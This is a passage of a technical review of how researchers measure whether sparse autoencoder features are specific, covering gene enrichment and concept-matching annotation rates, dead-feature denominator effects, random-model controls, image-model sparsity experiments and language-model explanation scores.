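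*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) changes the encoder instead, using matching pursuit. This method selects the feature that best fits the input, subtracts its contribution, and selects the next feature to fit what remains. Each selection therefore depends on what the earlier features left unexplained, which isn't possible with a single-pass encoder. According to Plascencia, the method captured hierarchical structure in synthetic data that ordinary SAEs missed. Neither matching pursuit nor Matryoshka training has been tested on Plascencia's crowded data, where ordinary SAEs recovered so few ground-truth features that there was little hierarchy to preserve.

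## How annotation rates are computed and what they measure

Researchers have no list of the features an SAE should find in a real model, so they compare the features it does find with catalogued concepts, such as gene pathways and protein domains. The annotation rate is the share of live features that pass a test for matching at least one of these concepts. Two common tests can both pass a feature that fires mainly on things other than the matched concept, so a high rate does not by itself show that the features are specific.

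### Gene enrichment

Geneformer and scGPT are models of single cells that represent a cell as a collection of genes and produce one activation vector per gene. An SAE feature therefore fires more strongly on some genes than on others, and gene enrichment tests whether its strongest genes have a known function in common. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, applied this test to SAEs trained on every layer of both models:

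1. Pass 100,000 held-out activation vectors through the SAE and discard the dead features.
2. Average each remaining feature's activation on each gene, and keep the 20 genes with the highest averages.
3. Count how many of the 20 belong to each known gene list. The lists come from five databases of biological processes, pathways, protein interactions and gene regulation.
4. Calculate how likely an overlap at least that large would be by chance, using Fisher's exact test.
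5. Correct for the number of lists tested. The feature counts as annotated if at least one list still passes.

For $n$ top genes and a pathway that contains $K$ of the $N$ known genes, the chance of an overlap of at least $x$ is

$$P(X\ge x)=\sum_{i\ge x}\frac{\binom{K}{i}\binom{N-K}{n-i}}{\binom{N}{n}}.$$

If a list of 20 top genes were instead drawn at random from 20,000 genes, it would share 0.1 genes on average with a 100-gene pathway. The probability of sharing 3 or more would be about 1 in 10,000, and of sharing 4 or more about 3 in a million.

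Whether that is rare enough depends on how many gene lists the researcher tests. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which Kendiukhov used, ranks the probabilities from smallest to largest and sets a looser cut-off for each successive rank. With 5,000 lists, the cut-off for the $r$-th smallest probability is $0.05\,r/5{,}000$, so the strictest is 1 in 100,000. An overlap needs at least 4 genes to pass it. But gene lists share many genes, and the same three genes may belong to many related pathways. If 20 lists have probabilities of 1 in 10,000 or less, the cut-off for the twentieth is 2 in 10,000, and all 20 pass.

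A feature can therefore receive an annotation because 4 of its 20 top genes belong to one pathway, even if the other 16 are unrelated to it. The test also excludes every gene outside the top 20, no matter how often the feature fires on it.

Some annotations will occur by chance. If the researcher corrects for multiple testing separately for each feature, a feature with a random gene list has up to a 5% chance of an annotation, or up to 25% if the researcher also corrects separately for each of the five databases. Chance overlaps are also more likely when top genes can come from only part of the genome. If the cells in the dataset express only 10,000 of the 20,000 genes, including the whole pathway, an overlap of 4 is about 15 times as likely as calculated above.

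### Rates from three single-cell models

*SAEs on AIDO.Cell* is a 2026 blog post about a third single-cell model. The table shows its result next to Kendiukhov's. All the SAEs are TopK with $k$ = 32.

| Model | Features per SAE | How many top genes | Annotation rate | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneformer, 18 layers | 4,608 | 20 | 52.4% | 81.7% |
| scGPT, 12 layers | 2,048 | 20 | 31.0% | 90.2% |
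| AIDO.Cell, layer 12 | 5,120 | varies by feature | about 64% | not reported |

The scGPT SAEs reconstruct their model better than the Geneformer SAEs do but have a much lower annotation rate. Dead features can't explain the difference, since they made up only 0.5% of the Geneformer features and 0.2% of the scGPT ones. Kendiukhov suggests that scGPT spreads information more evenly because it receives expression levels as continuous numbers, while Geneformer receives only the ranking of genes. The datasets also differed, with the Geneformer SAEs trained on a single cell line and the scGPT SAEs on immune, kidney and lung cells, so the comparison cannot isolate any one cause.

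Better reconstruction didn't come with a higher annotation rate within Geneformer either. At layer 4, the SAE explained 85.3% of the variance, and 53.9% of its live features had an annotation. At layer 16, it explained only 76.9%, but the annotation rate was slightly higher, at 54.7%.

*SAEs on AIDO.Cell* (2026) compares the 64% with about 34% for the raw neurons of the same layer. *Dissecting and Steering Cell Identity in a Single-Cell Foundation Model*, a conference paper on the same model, reports the same two figures. These figures can't be compared with Kendiukhov's because the AIDO.Cell test used a different rule for gene list length and only one database, the Gene Ontology.

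### Concept matching

Proteins allow a more direct test, because databases label individual amino acids. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained SAEs with 10,240 features on each of the six layers of ESM-2-8M, a small protein language model. They compared the features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, an expert-curated database.

They first scaled each feature so that its largest activation was 1. They then turned activations into yes-or-no predictions at five thresholds (0, 0.15, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8) and scored each feature against each concept by F1, using these versions of precision and recall:

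$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{amino acids where the feature fires inside the concept}}{\text{all amino acids where it fires}},$$

$$\text{recall}=\frac{\text{domains where it fires at least once}}{\text{all domains with the concept}}.$$

For each pair of feature and concept, they kept the threshold with the best F1. A pair counted as a match only if its F1 was above 0.5 on 25,000 proteins and again on another 25,000. The second check matters because 10,240 features, 433 concepts and five thresholds make 22 million combinations per layer, and some would score well by chance.

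Counting recall by domain corrects for the coarseness of the labels. One feature fires on two positions in each tyrosine recombinase domain, which is hundreds of amino acids long. Its precision is 1, but it covers only 1.1% of the labelled amino acids, so an ordinary F1 would be about 0.02. Since it fires in every such domain, its adjusted recall and F1 are both 1.

The F1 cut-off of 0.5 admits features that are not very specific. A feature with perfect recall passes if its precision is just over one third, so almost two thirds of the amino acids where it fires can lie outside the concept. Simon and Zou describe three features that all carry the label for one family of beta barrels, a barrel-shaped protein structure, and so count equally toward the annotation rate. One has an F1 of 0.998 and detects that family almost perfectly. The other two, with F1 scores of 0.793 and 0.611, also fire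 on other beta barrels. If their recall is close to 1, their precision is about 0.66 and 0.44.

The best threshold can also hide weak activations. A feature that matches a concept perfectly above 0.8 may fire on many unrelated amino acids below that level.

### Generic terms and information content

Annotations also differ in how informative they are. Suppose a Gene Ontology term covers 5,000 of 20,000 genes, as a broad one like "cellular process" might. A random list of 20 genes would contain 5 of them on average, and an overlap of 15 has a probability of about 4 in a million. A feature with that overlap passes the strictest cut-off in the earlier example, but its annotation hardly narrows down what it responds to.

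A common remedy is to weight each term by its information content,

$$\text{IC}(t)=-\log_2 p(t),$$

where $p(t)$ is the share of genes that carry the term. The 5,000-gene term has an information content of 2 bits and a 100-gene pathway has 7.6. For each feature, *SAEs on AIDO.Cell* uses the highest information content among the terms that pass. SAE features scored higher than raw neurons on this measure, so their annotations were more specific as well as more common.

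But independent component analysis (ICA) produced nearly the same distribution of scores as the SAE. ICA is an older method that looks for statistically independent directions in the data, without an SAE's wide dictionary or limit on active features. In this model, then, getting features more specific than raw neurons did not require an SAE.

Information content measures how narrow the term is, which isn't quite the same as how specific the feature is. A feature with 4 of its 20 top genes in a 100-gene pathway gets the same 7.6 bits as a feature with all 20 in it. Taking the maximum also lets one narrow term outweigh any number of broad ones.

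### The length of the gene list

The same proportion of matching genes is much stronger evidence in a long list than in a short one. For a 100-gene pathway, 2 matches among 20 top genes and 10 matches among 100 are both a 10% match rate. The probability of getting that many matches by chance is 0.4% for the shorter list and less than 1 in 10 billion for the longer one, so only the longer list passes the significance threshold.

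The AIDO.Cell study lets each feature set its own length through the participation ratio, an estimate of how many genes the feature depends on:

$$\text{PR}_i=\frac{\big(\sum_j F_{ij}^2\big)^2}{\sum_j F_{ij}^4}.$$

$F_{ij}$ is the average activation of feature $i$ on gene $j$. A feature that fires equally on 25 genes has a ratio of 25. A feature that averages 10 on one gene and 1 on each of twenty others has a ratio of 1.4. Ratios in the study ranged from single genes into the thousands, with a median of about 25.

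This avoids padding a narrow feature's list with irrelevant genes, but it makes the test harder for the most selective features to pass. A single gene has a 0.5% chance of falling in a 100-gene pathway, so a one-gene list has almost no chance of remaining significant after correction for thousands of terms. Broad features have long lists, which give the test much more statistical power. If a sparser SAE had more single-gene features, its annotation rate could fall because its features had become more selective.

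### What annotations miss

Databases are incomplete, so some activations counted as false positives are correct. Simon and Zou found a feature that fires on the Nudix box, a short protein motif. It fired strongly on one protein that had no Nudix label in Swiss-Prot, so the activation counted as a false positive, but another database lists the motif for that protein. Missing labels lower measured precision and can leave a perfectly specific feature without an annotation.

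It's harder to tell what the many unannotated features represent. Across layers, fewer than 20% of the InterPLM features are labeled with Swiss-Prot concepts. In Geneformer, Kendiukhov grouped features that tend to fire together and found that 95–98.5% of unannotated features share a group with annotated ones. That is weak evidence of biological meaning, as Kendiukhov acknowledges, because each layer has only 6 to 12 groups and they cover nearly every feature.

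Unannotated features can still have a large effect on the model. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) maps how features in layer 5 of Geneformer affect later ones and finds that the most connected features are mostly unannotated. Earlier maps were distorted because they started from annotated features. This study also annotated features differently, using the 50 genes whose vectors lie closest to a feature's decoder direction, so its labels describe what the feature writes rather than when it fires.

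An annotation doesn't guarantee that a feature has a specific effect. Kendiukhov chose 50 richly annotated features at layer 11 of Geneformer and set each to zero. The median feature changed the model's output for its annotated genes 2.36 times as much as for other genes, but for 20 of the 50 the ratio was no higher than 2. A harder test used cells in which experimenters had suppressed a transcription factor, a protein that controls other genes. The resulting feature changes matched the factor's known targets for only 3 of 48 transcription factors. The annotations evidently reflect which genes tend to appear together more than which genes control others.

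### When a language model writes the labels

A language model can write a description for any feature, whereas a database may have no label for it. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (Hu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a published SAE for the protein model ESMC. GPT-5 agents wrote descriptions for all 16,384 of the SAE's features, including 3,096 structural motifs, 2,984 ligand-binding sites and 1,189 catalytic functions. If any description counted as an annotation, the annotation rate would be 100% by construction, at any level of sparsity.

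Hu and colleagues show that the features are useful. A simple classifier using them predicted the correct enzyme subclass for 78.9% of test proteins, compared with 57.3% for one using three-letter fragments of the sequence. This result tests the features but not their descriptions.

Feature descriptions need to be tested separately from concept matches. Simon and Zou had Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe 1,200 InterPLM features and then use the descriptions to predict how strongly each feature would activate on other proteins. The predictions had a median correlation of 0.72 with the true activations. How well a description predicted a feature's activity was almost unrelated to how well the feature matched a Swiss-Prot concept (a correlation of 0.11).

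Rarity is also a poor measure of specificity. Biohub's *ESMC SAE Overview* describes an optional weighting that multiplies each activation by $\log(N/f)$, where $N$ is the number of proteins and $f$ is the number on which the feature fires. This favours features that fire on few proteins over those that fire on nearly all of them. But a feature that fires on two unrelated kinds of rare protein gets the same weight as one that fires on a single kind, if both fire on the same number of proteins.

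### The denominator effect

Since the annotation rate divides by the number of live features, it can rise when features die. Suppose researchers train two SAEs with 10,000 features each (the numbers are invented):

| | Smaller λ | Larger λ |
|---|---|---|
| Live features | 8,000 | 3,000 |
| Annotated | 2,400 | 1,500 |
| Unannotated | 5,600 | 1,500 |
| Annotation rate | 30% | 50% |
| Annotated share of all 10,000 | 24% | 15% |

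The rate can rise from 30% to 50% without any feature changing what it responds to, so the increase alone doesn't show that features became more specific. This happens if 4,100 unannotated features and 900 annotated ones die, because 63% of the annotated features survive but only 27% of the unannotated ones. If annotated and unannotated features died in equal proportions, 900 of the remaining 3,000 would be annotated and the rate would stay at 30%.

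Losing uninformative features may still be useful, because the researcher has fewer of them to look through. But this only changes which features stay live, and the larger λ also leaves 900 fewer annotated features. Dividing the number of annotated features by the width, instead of by the number of live features, reverses the trend.

Real SAEs trained with different λ have different features, so researchers can't simply match each feature in one SAE to a feature in another. They can report the number of annotated features alongside the annotation rate, and compare how precise those features are. If the rate rises but the precision of annotated features stays the same, feature deaths are the more likely explanation.

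### Annotation rate and concept coverage

Even the number of annotated features can be misleading, because many features may match the same concept. Concept coverage avoids this by counting each concept once. Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025) reported both measures in *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* for four SAEs trained on ESM2 models with 8 million and 3 billion parameters. Each SAE had 20,480 features and an L0 of 100, and a feature had to have an F1 above 0.5 for a concept to count as a match.

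| ESM2 model | SAE | Concepts covered, of 476 | Feature–concept matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million parameters | Matryoshka | 72 | 287 |
| 8 million parameters | TopK | 95 | 844 |
| 3 billion parameters | Matryoshka | 233 | 2,677 |
| 3 billion parameters | TopK | 233 | 2,461 |

On the small model, the TopK SAE had almost three times as many matches as the Matryoshka SAE but covered only a third more concepts. On the large model, the two SAEs covered the same number of concepts with different numbers of matches. The large model's SAEs had 11 matches per covered concept on average.

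Feature splitting makes the problem worse, and the direction of the error depends on the test. Biohub gives the example of a small dictionary with one feature for all metal-binding sites and a larger one with separate features for zinc fingers, iron–sulphur clusters and calcium-binding loops. Suppose the three kinds are equally common and the database has only a general label for metal binding. Each new feature then has perfect precision but a recall of one third, which gives an F1 of exactly 0.5. The InterPLM test requires more than 0.5, so switching to the more specific features would reduce the number of annotated features from one to zero. Under an enrichment test, the number could rise to three, because the top examples of all three features carry the label.

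Absorption similarly lowers F1, since it reduces a general feature's recall but not its precision. An F1-based rate can therefore fall even as specificity rises.

Some researchers start with the concepts and look for the best feature for each one. In *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, SAE features from the DNA model Evo2 did better than raw entries of the activation vector on 42 of 55 genomic concepts, and 26 of the 55 had an F1 above 0.7. Dead and duplicate features don't directly affect such a score, but a wider dictionary has an advantage because it gives each concept more candidates.

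### Comparison with neurons

The SAE's advantage over neurons in InterPLM depends on the measure. In the best layer, 2,548 SAE features matched a Swiss-Prot concept, compared with at most 46 neurons. That is 55 times as many, but the SAE has 32 times as many units, so the shares of units that matched are closer, at 25% and 14%. The SAE has a clearer advantage in coverage, with its features matching up to 143 concepts, compared with up to 15 for neurons.

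Neurons may also be a weak baseline. Both InterPLM and the AIDO.Cell study compare SAE features with entries of the residual stream, and Cunningham and colleagues found that such entries in a language model were no more interpretable than random directions. If this also holds in biological models, AIDO.Cell's 34% may be roughly the rate for random directions, and methods such as ICA would be a more demanding comparison.

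### Randomised models

Another control checks whether the annotations depend on anything the model learned. Simon and Zou shuffled the weights of ESM-2, trained new SAEs on the resulting activations and repeated the test. No features matched a Swiss-Prot concept, though hundreds matched individual amino acid types. So InterPLM's matches reflect what ESM-2 learned.

Scores based on language-model descriptions don't separate trained and random models nearly as well. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions with random weights. A language model described each feature, then used the description to judge which tokens in a text activated it. In many settings, features from random models scored about as well as features from trained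 ones. A control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random was wider in small models, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that such scores separate the two in a one-layer model. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, also found only slightly higher scores for a trained model than for a random one.

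Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens, and their results may help explain why the random models do so well. In random models, features tend to fire on one token or a few, which makes them easy to describe. In trained models, features spread over more tokens in later layers, as would be expected of abstract concepts. A feature that fires only on one word is highly specific by the definition used here, but a random network can produce such a feature because the words are already distinct in its input. A model that has learned nothing can therefore still have a high rate of specific, describable features.

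The two controls are consistent given the concepts tested. Random models produce features for amino acids and words, which are properties of single inputs, but not for protein domains, which depend on context. An annotation test can therefore provide evidence of learning only if its concepts require context.

### Partly random autoencoders

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and restricted what the SAE could learn. One version had fixed random decoder directions, and another had a fixed random encoder. In a third, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. On Gemma-2-2B, the restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for automated interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of how well single features identify known concepts, they scored 0.69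 against 0.72.

The third version is less random than it sounds. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any given direction perpendicular to that starting point. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so training can still align features with particular directions far more closely than chance would. The encoder is also trained without this constraint. The results show that high scores don't require a fully learned dictionary, but they don't show that the features in these SAEs were meaningless.

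Beating an easy control is little evidence that a feature matches a concept. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), a feature matches a concept if its enrichment score exceeds 4. None of 16 controls, including random directions, scored above 1.2, while between 605 and 1,453 features passed in each of four SAEs. But under an earlier definition of the concepts, one kind of control, built to imitate a real feature, had scored 69 in one SAE. Whether a control scores high can therefore depend as much on how researchers define a concept as on the features. For language-model descriptions, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) adds a control that shuffles the descriptions among features, so that a feature's own description has to score higher than a wrong one.

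### Selectivity and reconstruction in medical records

Few studies compare an SAE with other sparse codes on both selectivity and reconstruction. *TRAIL-UKB* (Antal, Csutora and colleagues, 2026) does so for a model that processes the diagnosis histories of 502,383 people in the UK Biobank. Its SAEs had 7,712 live features across two layers.

They also dealt with a confounder that most annotation tests ignore. A feature that fires on reflux will seem to select for gastritis, because many people with reflux also have gastritis. Antal and colleagues therefore calculate what context to expect from the diagnoses on which a feature fires:

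$$Q_f(b)=\sum_t \pi_{ft}\,B_t(b).$$

Here $\pi_{ft}$ is the share of feature $f$'s activation that falls on diagnosis $t$, and $B_t(b)$ is how often that diagnosis occurs in context $b$ across the whole population. For one reflux feature, the formula predicts gastritis or duodenitis in 31.2% of its activation. The actual figure is 99.6%, so the feature selects for reflux with gastritis or duodenitis. In a comparison with the whole population, even a plain reflux feature would have shown some of this selectivity.

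The table compares the SAE with four simpler codes. Selectivity is the median distance, corrected for chance, between a feature's observed and expected distributions of age, date and similar context. A selectivity of 0 means no difference. Rule recovery measures how well a short rule, such as "appendicitis before age 30", predicts when the feature fires, with 1 being perfect prediction.

| Code | Active units | FVU | Selectivity | Rule recovery |
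|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 18.3 | 0.002 | 0.214 | 0.699 |
| Raw entries above a threshold | 14.0 | 0.809 | 0.467 | 0.751 |
| Principal components above a threshold | 14.1 | 0.786 | 0.126 | 0.636 |
| Random directions, top $k$ | 14.0 | 0.672 | 0.435 | 0.220 |
| Learned dictionary, top $k$ | 14.0 | 0.075 | 0.414 | 0.300 |

The SAE reconstructs far better than any other code, but three of the four alternatives are more selective. Raw entries that fire only above a threshold have the highest selectivity and the clearest rules, though they leave 81% of the variance unexplained. Even random directions are twice as selective as the SAE's features. These comparisons use medians, which don't show how the best features perform. The top tenth of SAE features scored 1.00 on rule recovery, compared with at least 0.913 for the top tenth of raw entries.

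The comparison did not control for the number of active units, which was higher for the SAE, or for the number of features with enough activations to analyse, which ranged from 1,024 for raw entries to 8,184 for the learned dictionary. Antal and colleagues also note that a poor reconstruction doesn't make the individual features uninformative. But a unit that fires only on extreme values can be very selective even when the code as a whole loses most of the activation, so a gain in selectivity after raising λ needs checking against what the SAE no longer represents.

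## Whether sparser autoencoders have more specific features

In image models, the inputs that activate each feature become more similar to one another as L0 falls, and feature deaths don't explain the trend. Results from language models depend on how researchers measure specificity. The biological studies that use annotation rates mostly report them at a single sparsity level, so they provide little evidence about the effect of changing it.

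Part of the difficulty is that the claim can mean three things:

- The average live feature is more specific.
- A particular feature, such as one for Arabic script, fires less often on anything else.
- More concepts have a specific feature of their own.

One of these can be true without the others. If a larger λ only kills vague features, average specificity rises even though the surviving features haven't changed and no concept has gained a feature. If a feature comes to fire only on the clearest cases of its concept, it becomes more specific, but the SAE doesn't cover any new concepts.

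To tell these apart, a study would have to report λ or k, the number of live features, reconstruction quality and the annotation rate for the same SAEs. Such studies are rare. The closest one reports all of these except the annotation rate, and uses two other measures of specificity instead.

### Image models at three values of k

In *Beyond the Hard Budget*, Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026) trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 features on the outputs of three image models: CLIP, SigLIP2 and a vision transformer (ViT) trained to classify photographs. They set k to 32, 64 or 128, kept the other settings fixed and averaged the results over three random seeds.

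Their main measure is a monosemanticity score, which is higher when the images that most strongly activate a feature resemble one another. They also measured class purity on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 labelled classes. Class purity is the share of a feature's activating images that belong to the class on which it fires most often. The table shows the results for SAEs trained on ImageNet.

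| Model | k | Variance explained | Dead features | Monosemanticity | Class purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 32 | 77.5% | 22 | 0.498 | 0.220 |
| CLIP | 64 | 82.4% | 4 | 0.464 | 0.150 |
| CLIP | 128 | 87.3% | 2 | 0.424 | 0.103 |
| SigLIP2 | 32 | 77.4% | 177 | 0.586 | 0.285 |
| SigLIP2 | 64 | 82.7% | 200 | 0.576 | 0.240 |
| SigLIP2 | 128 | 87.1% | 120 | 0.560 | 0.188 |
| ViT | 32 | 77.6% | 0 | 0.346 | 0.244 |
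| ViT | 64 | 80.8% | 0 | 0.239 | 0.127 |
| ViT | 128 | 83.9% | 0 | 0.155 | 0.065 |

Sparser SAEs scored higher on both measures in all three models. Monosemanticity also rose with sparsity on a second image collection, Open Images. At most 200 of the 8,192 features were dead, and the ViT SAEs had no dead features, so the loss of vague features does not explain the higher average. This is good evidence that the average live feature becomes more specific, at least by these measures.

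However, the fall in class purity is partly arithmetic. The ImageNet validation set has 50 images per class and 50,000 in total. At k = 32, the average feature fires on 195 of them. At most 50 of those can share a class, so its purity can't exceed 50/195, or 0.26. The limit is 0.13 at k = 64 and 0.06 at k = 128. The ViT's purity is almost exactly at these limits. A feature that fired on every dog image and nothing else would have a purity below 0.01, because ImageNet divides dogs into more than 100 classes.

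Monosemanticity has no such fixed limit, but it is also higher for narrow features, because photographs of one dog breed resemble each other more than photographs of dogs in general. Both measures therefore show that features in sparser SAEs respond to narrower sets of images, but not whether a feature for a broad concept fires on fewer wrong images.

### More specific features at the same L0

Jacquier and colleagues' main experiment shows that features can become more specific without any change in L0. A TopK SAE discards every activation outside the top k, so its main loss doesn't penalize a feature for having activations just below the cutoff on many unrelated images. The same activation would be in the top k on an image where other features activate less strongly.

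Jacquier and colleagues added a penalty on these unselected activations:

$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big\|\mathbf{m}\odot(\mathbf{a}_n-\mathbf{f}_n)\big\|_1.$$

Here $\mathbf{a}_n$ holds the activations for image $n$ before the TopK step and $\mathbf{f}_n$ holds those that remain after it, so their difference contains only what TopK discarded. The mask $\mathbf{m}$ limits the penalty to features that TopK selected for at least one image in the batch, because penalizing the others could stop them from ever activating.

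For the ViT at k = 32 on ImageNet, the penalty raised monosemanticity from 0.346 to 0.474 and class purity from 0.244 to 0.384. Explained variance also rose slightly, from 77.6% to 78.0%. Purity is now well above the limit for a feature that fires at the average rate. Since L0 was the same, many features must fire on fewer images than average while others fire on more.

Adding the penalty often raised monosemanticity more than halving k did. In five of the six combinations of model and image collection, an SAE with k = 64 and the penalty had higher monosemanticity than a plain one with k = 32, and explained 5 to 7 percentage points more of the variance. Class purity was still higher in the plain SAE with k = 32, as expected from the arithmetic.

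Their other penalty divides the L1 norm of the activations by their L2 norm. For $n$ equal activations, this ratio is $\sqrt{n}$ whatever their size, so lowering it concentrates activation in fewer features without rewarding shrinkage. The gains were smaller, with practically none for SigLIP2 on ImageNet. This penalty also tended to increase the number of dead features. For SigLIP2 on Open Images at k = 64, it rose from 140 to 254, whereas the penalty on unselected activations lowered it to 83.

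Jacquier and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty for its effect on monosemanticity, among settings that kept reconstruction level with the baseline. That choice favours their method on this measure. But they chose the strengths on validation data and reported results on test data, and the gains held over a broad range of strengths. Class purity also improved, although they had not selected for it.

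### Trait descriptions from insect photographs

A study of insect photographs seems to suggest the opposite. Pahuja, Stevens and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Image-Level Morphological Trait Annotation for Organismal Images*, found that less sparse SAEs led to slightly better descriptions of body parts. They trained ReLU SAEs on the image model DINOv2 and looked for features that were more common in one species than in its genus. They marked the regions where those features fired, and a vision-language model described those regions. Three experts rated the descriptions on a five-point scale.

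The table shows results from 1,000 images. The frequency threshold is the smallest share of a species' activations that a feature needed to be included.

| λ | L0 | Squared error | Frequency threshold | Descriptions produced | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 1,081 | 0.0088 | 0.01 | 60 | 3.84 |
| 0.0004 | 690 | 0.027 | 0.01 | 20 | 3.58 |
| 0.0004 | 690 | 0.027 | 0.003 | 7,897 | 3.91 |
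| 0.0008 | 242 | 0.054 | 0.003 | 3,060 | 3.87 |

Only rows with the same threshold are comparable. The less sparse SAE scored 0.26 points higher in one pair and 0.04 higher in the other. The experts rated at most 30 descriptions per setting, and if ratings differ by about a point between descriptions, chance alone would often produce gaps of 0.26. Using an SAE at all had a much larger benefit. With three images per prompt, ratings rose from 3.15 without marked regions to 3.91 with them.

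The ratings also measure the whole procedure rather than the features. A feature that fires on wings and on half the background could still lead to a good description if the marked region showed a wing. Pahuja and colleagues suggest that less sparse SAEs do better because more active features cover more of the insect's anatomy. This explanation is more about how many concepts have a feature than how specific each feature is, and it is compatible with the results from CLIP, SigLIP2 and the ViT.

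The sparsest SAE here had almost twice as many active features as the least sparse one that Jacquier and colleagues trained, so the sparsity ranges don't overlap. With an L0 of 690, an SAE uses nearly as many numbers as the 768 in DINOv2's output, and with an L0 of 1,081 it uses more.

### What explanation scores measure

Language models rarely come with a list of concepts, so most tests of their SAE features rely on explanations written by another language model. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) reviews the main ways of scoring these explanations. In the original method, which OpenAI published in 2023 and Cunningham and colleagues used, a language model predicts a feature's activations from its explanation, and the explanation is scored by how well the predictions correlate with the actual activations.

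Gao and colleagues objected that this method rewards explanations that are too broad. If a feature fires only on "don't stop" and "can't stop", the explanation "stop" can still get a high score. The problem worsens as features become sparser and more specific, so the score is a poor way to detect an increase in specificity.

Gao and colleagues therefore scored the precision and recall of explanations separately. An explanation's precision is the share of tokens matching it on which the feature fires, which is the feature's sensitivity to the concept described. Its recall is the share of the feature's activations that match the explanation, which is the feature's specificity for that concept. The names are easy to misread because they describe the explanation instead of the feature. For example, the feature above is perfectly specific for the concept "stop", since it fires only on tokens that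 belong to the concept, but the explanation has perfect recall and low precision.

Anthropic's 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet had Claude 3 use a rubric to rate how relevant a feature's explanation was to text on which the feature fired. This tests specificity fairly directly but doesn't test sensitivity, because it leaves out text on which the feature should have fired but didn't. The study examined SAEs with 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, so it mainly compared widths.

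*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo et al.) uses detection scoring, in which a model reads a feature's explanation and decides whether a whole passage activates the feature. The test includes passages that activate it, from weakly to strongly, and random passages that don't. An explanation loses points if it is so broad that it matches random passages, or so narrow that it misses passages that activate the feature. Explanations written from only the strongest activations tended to be too narrow.

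None of these scores measures how many concepts a feature responds to. Zhang and Wang point out that a feature responding to five unrelated things can score well if its explanation lists all five. Better explanation scores in a sparser SAE would therefore be only indirect evidence that its features are more specific.

### Explanation scores across sparsity levels

SAEBench, the collection of standard tests, includes a detection score and SAEs at six sparsity levels. Zhang and Wang compared results for 246 of these SAEs, which cover two language models, three widths and seven designs. Explanation scores had a rank correlation of −0.66 with loss recovered, and −0.88 among SAEs with 4,096 features. SAEs that preserved the model's predictions better tended to have features that were harder to explain.

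Sparser SAEs usually reconstruct worse, so this correlation suggests that their average feature is easier to explain. But it doesn't isolate the effect of sparsity, because the SAEs also differ in design and the correlation uses loss recovered instead of L0.

Zhang and Wang's own test gave a much weaker result. They call it Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation (DAME), and it works as follows:

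1. Choose 80 features from an SAE, with equal numbers from four groups that range from the most to the least dominant.
2. Show a language model the 20 passages that activate a feature most strongly, and have it write a one-sentence explanation.
3. Give the model three other passages, with high, middle and low activation, and have it rank them using only the explanation.
4. Repeat the ranking 20 times and record how often the order is exactly right.

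Guessing gives the right order 17% of the time. A model that always identified the weakest passage but guessed between the other two would score 50%. Average scores in the study were between 60% and 65%.

Zhang and Wang calculated the correlation between L0 and this score separately for 88 groups of SAEs, controlling for width and design. Sparser SAEs had better scores in 53 groups and worse scores in 35. If the groups were independent, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 7% of the time. Three of the 88 correlations were statistically significant, fewer than the four or five expected by chance at a 5% threshold.

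The test would have missed all but the strongest trends, though, because most groups contained only six sparsity levels (for the SAEs from SAEBench) or three (for those that Zhang and Wang trained). Sparsity probably had no large, consistent effect on this score. The ten best SAEs had L0 values from 23 to 1,492.

The two tests probably disagree because they penalise different mistakes. Suppose a feature fires strongly on Arabic and weakly on Hebrew, and its explanation mentions only Arabic. The Hebrew passages lower the feature's score on a detection test. In DAME, Hebrew passages with weak activations belong at the bottom of the ranking, where the explanation would put them. DAME can therefore miss weak, unspecific activations, which are the ones a stronger sparsity penalty is most likely to remove.

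DAME detects errors about activation strength that detection tests miss. Zhang and Wang made wrong explanations for 80 synthetic features by swapping strong and moderate activations without changing whether the feature fires. DAME scored the correct explanation higher for all 80 features, while yes-or-no scoring did so for at most 22.

DAME also leaves out rare features. A feature must fire in at least 80 passages, and a typical run uses 1,600 passages of 16 tokens each, so the cutoff is 5% of passages. In an SAE with 65,536 features and an L0 of 40, the average feature fires on 0.06% of tokens, or in roughly 1% of such passages. DAME would exclude most features in that SAE, including many of the narrow ones that sparsity is supposed to produce.

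Zhang and Wang collected explanation scores for SAE configurations and also ranked the configurations on a combination of the share of dead features, L0 and squared error. The ranking correlated at 0.36 with the overall DAME score and at 0.71 with the score for the most dominant features. This gives some support to researchers who, as is often done, use these three numbers as a rough guide to feature quality. It doesn't isolate the effect of sparsity, because the ranking rewards both low L0 and good reconstruction.

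### Specific activation and specific effects

A feature can fire on only one concept and still affect how the model handles others. SAEBench includes two tests of such effects. Targeted Probe Perturbation removes the features most closely tied to one class of text and checks whether the model loses more information about that class than about other classes. RAVEL tests whether swapping features between two entities, such as two cities, changes one attribute without changing the others.

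The table shows Zhang and Wang's rank correlations between loss recovered and each kind of score.

| Test | All widths | 4,096 features | 65,536 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation score | −0.66 | −0.88 | not reported separately |
| Targeted Probe Perturbation | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
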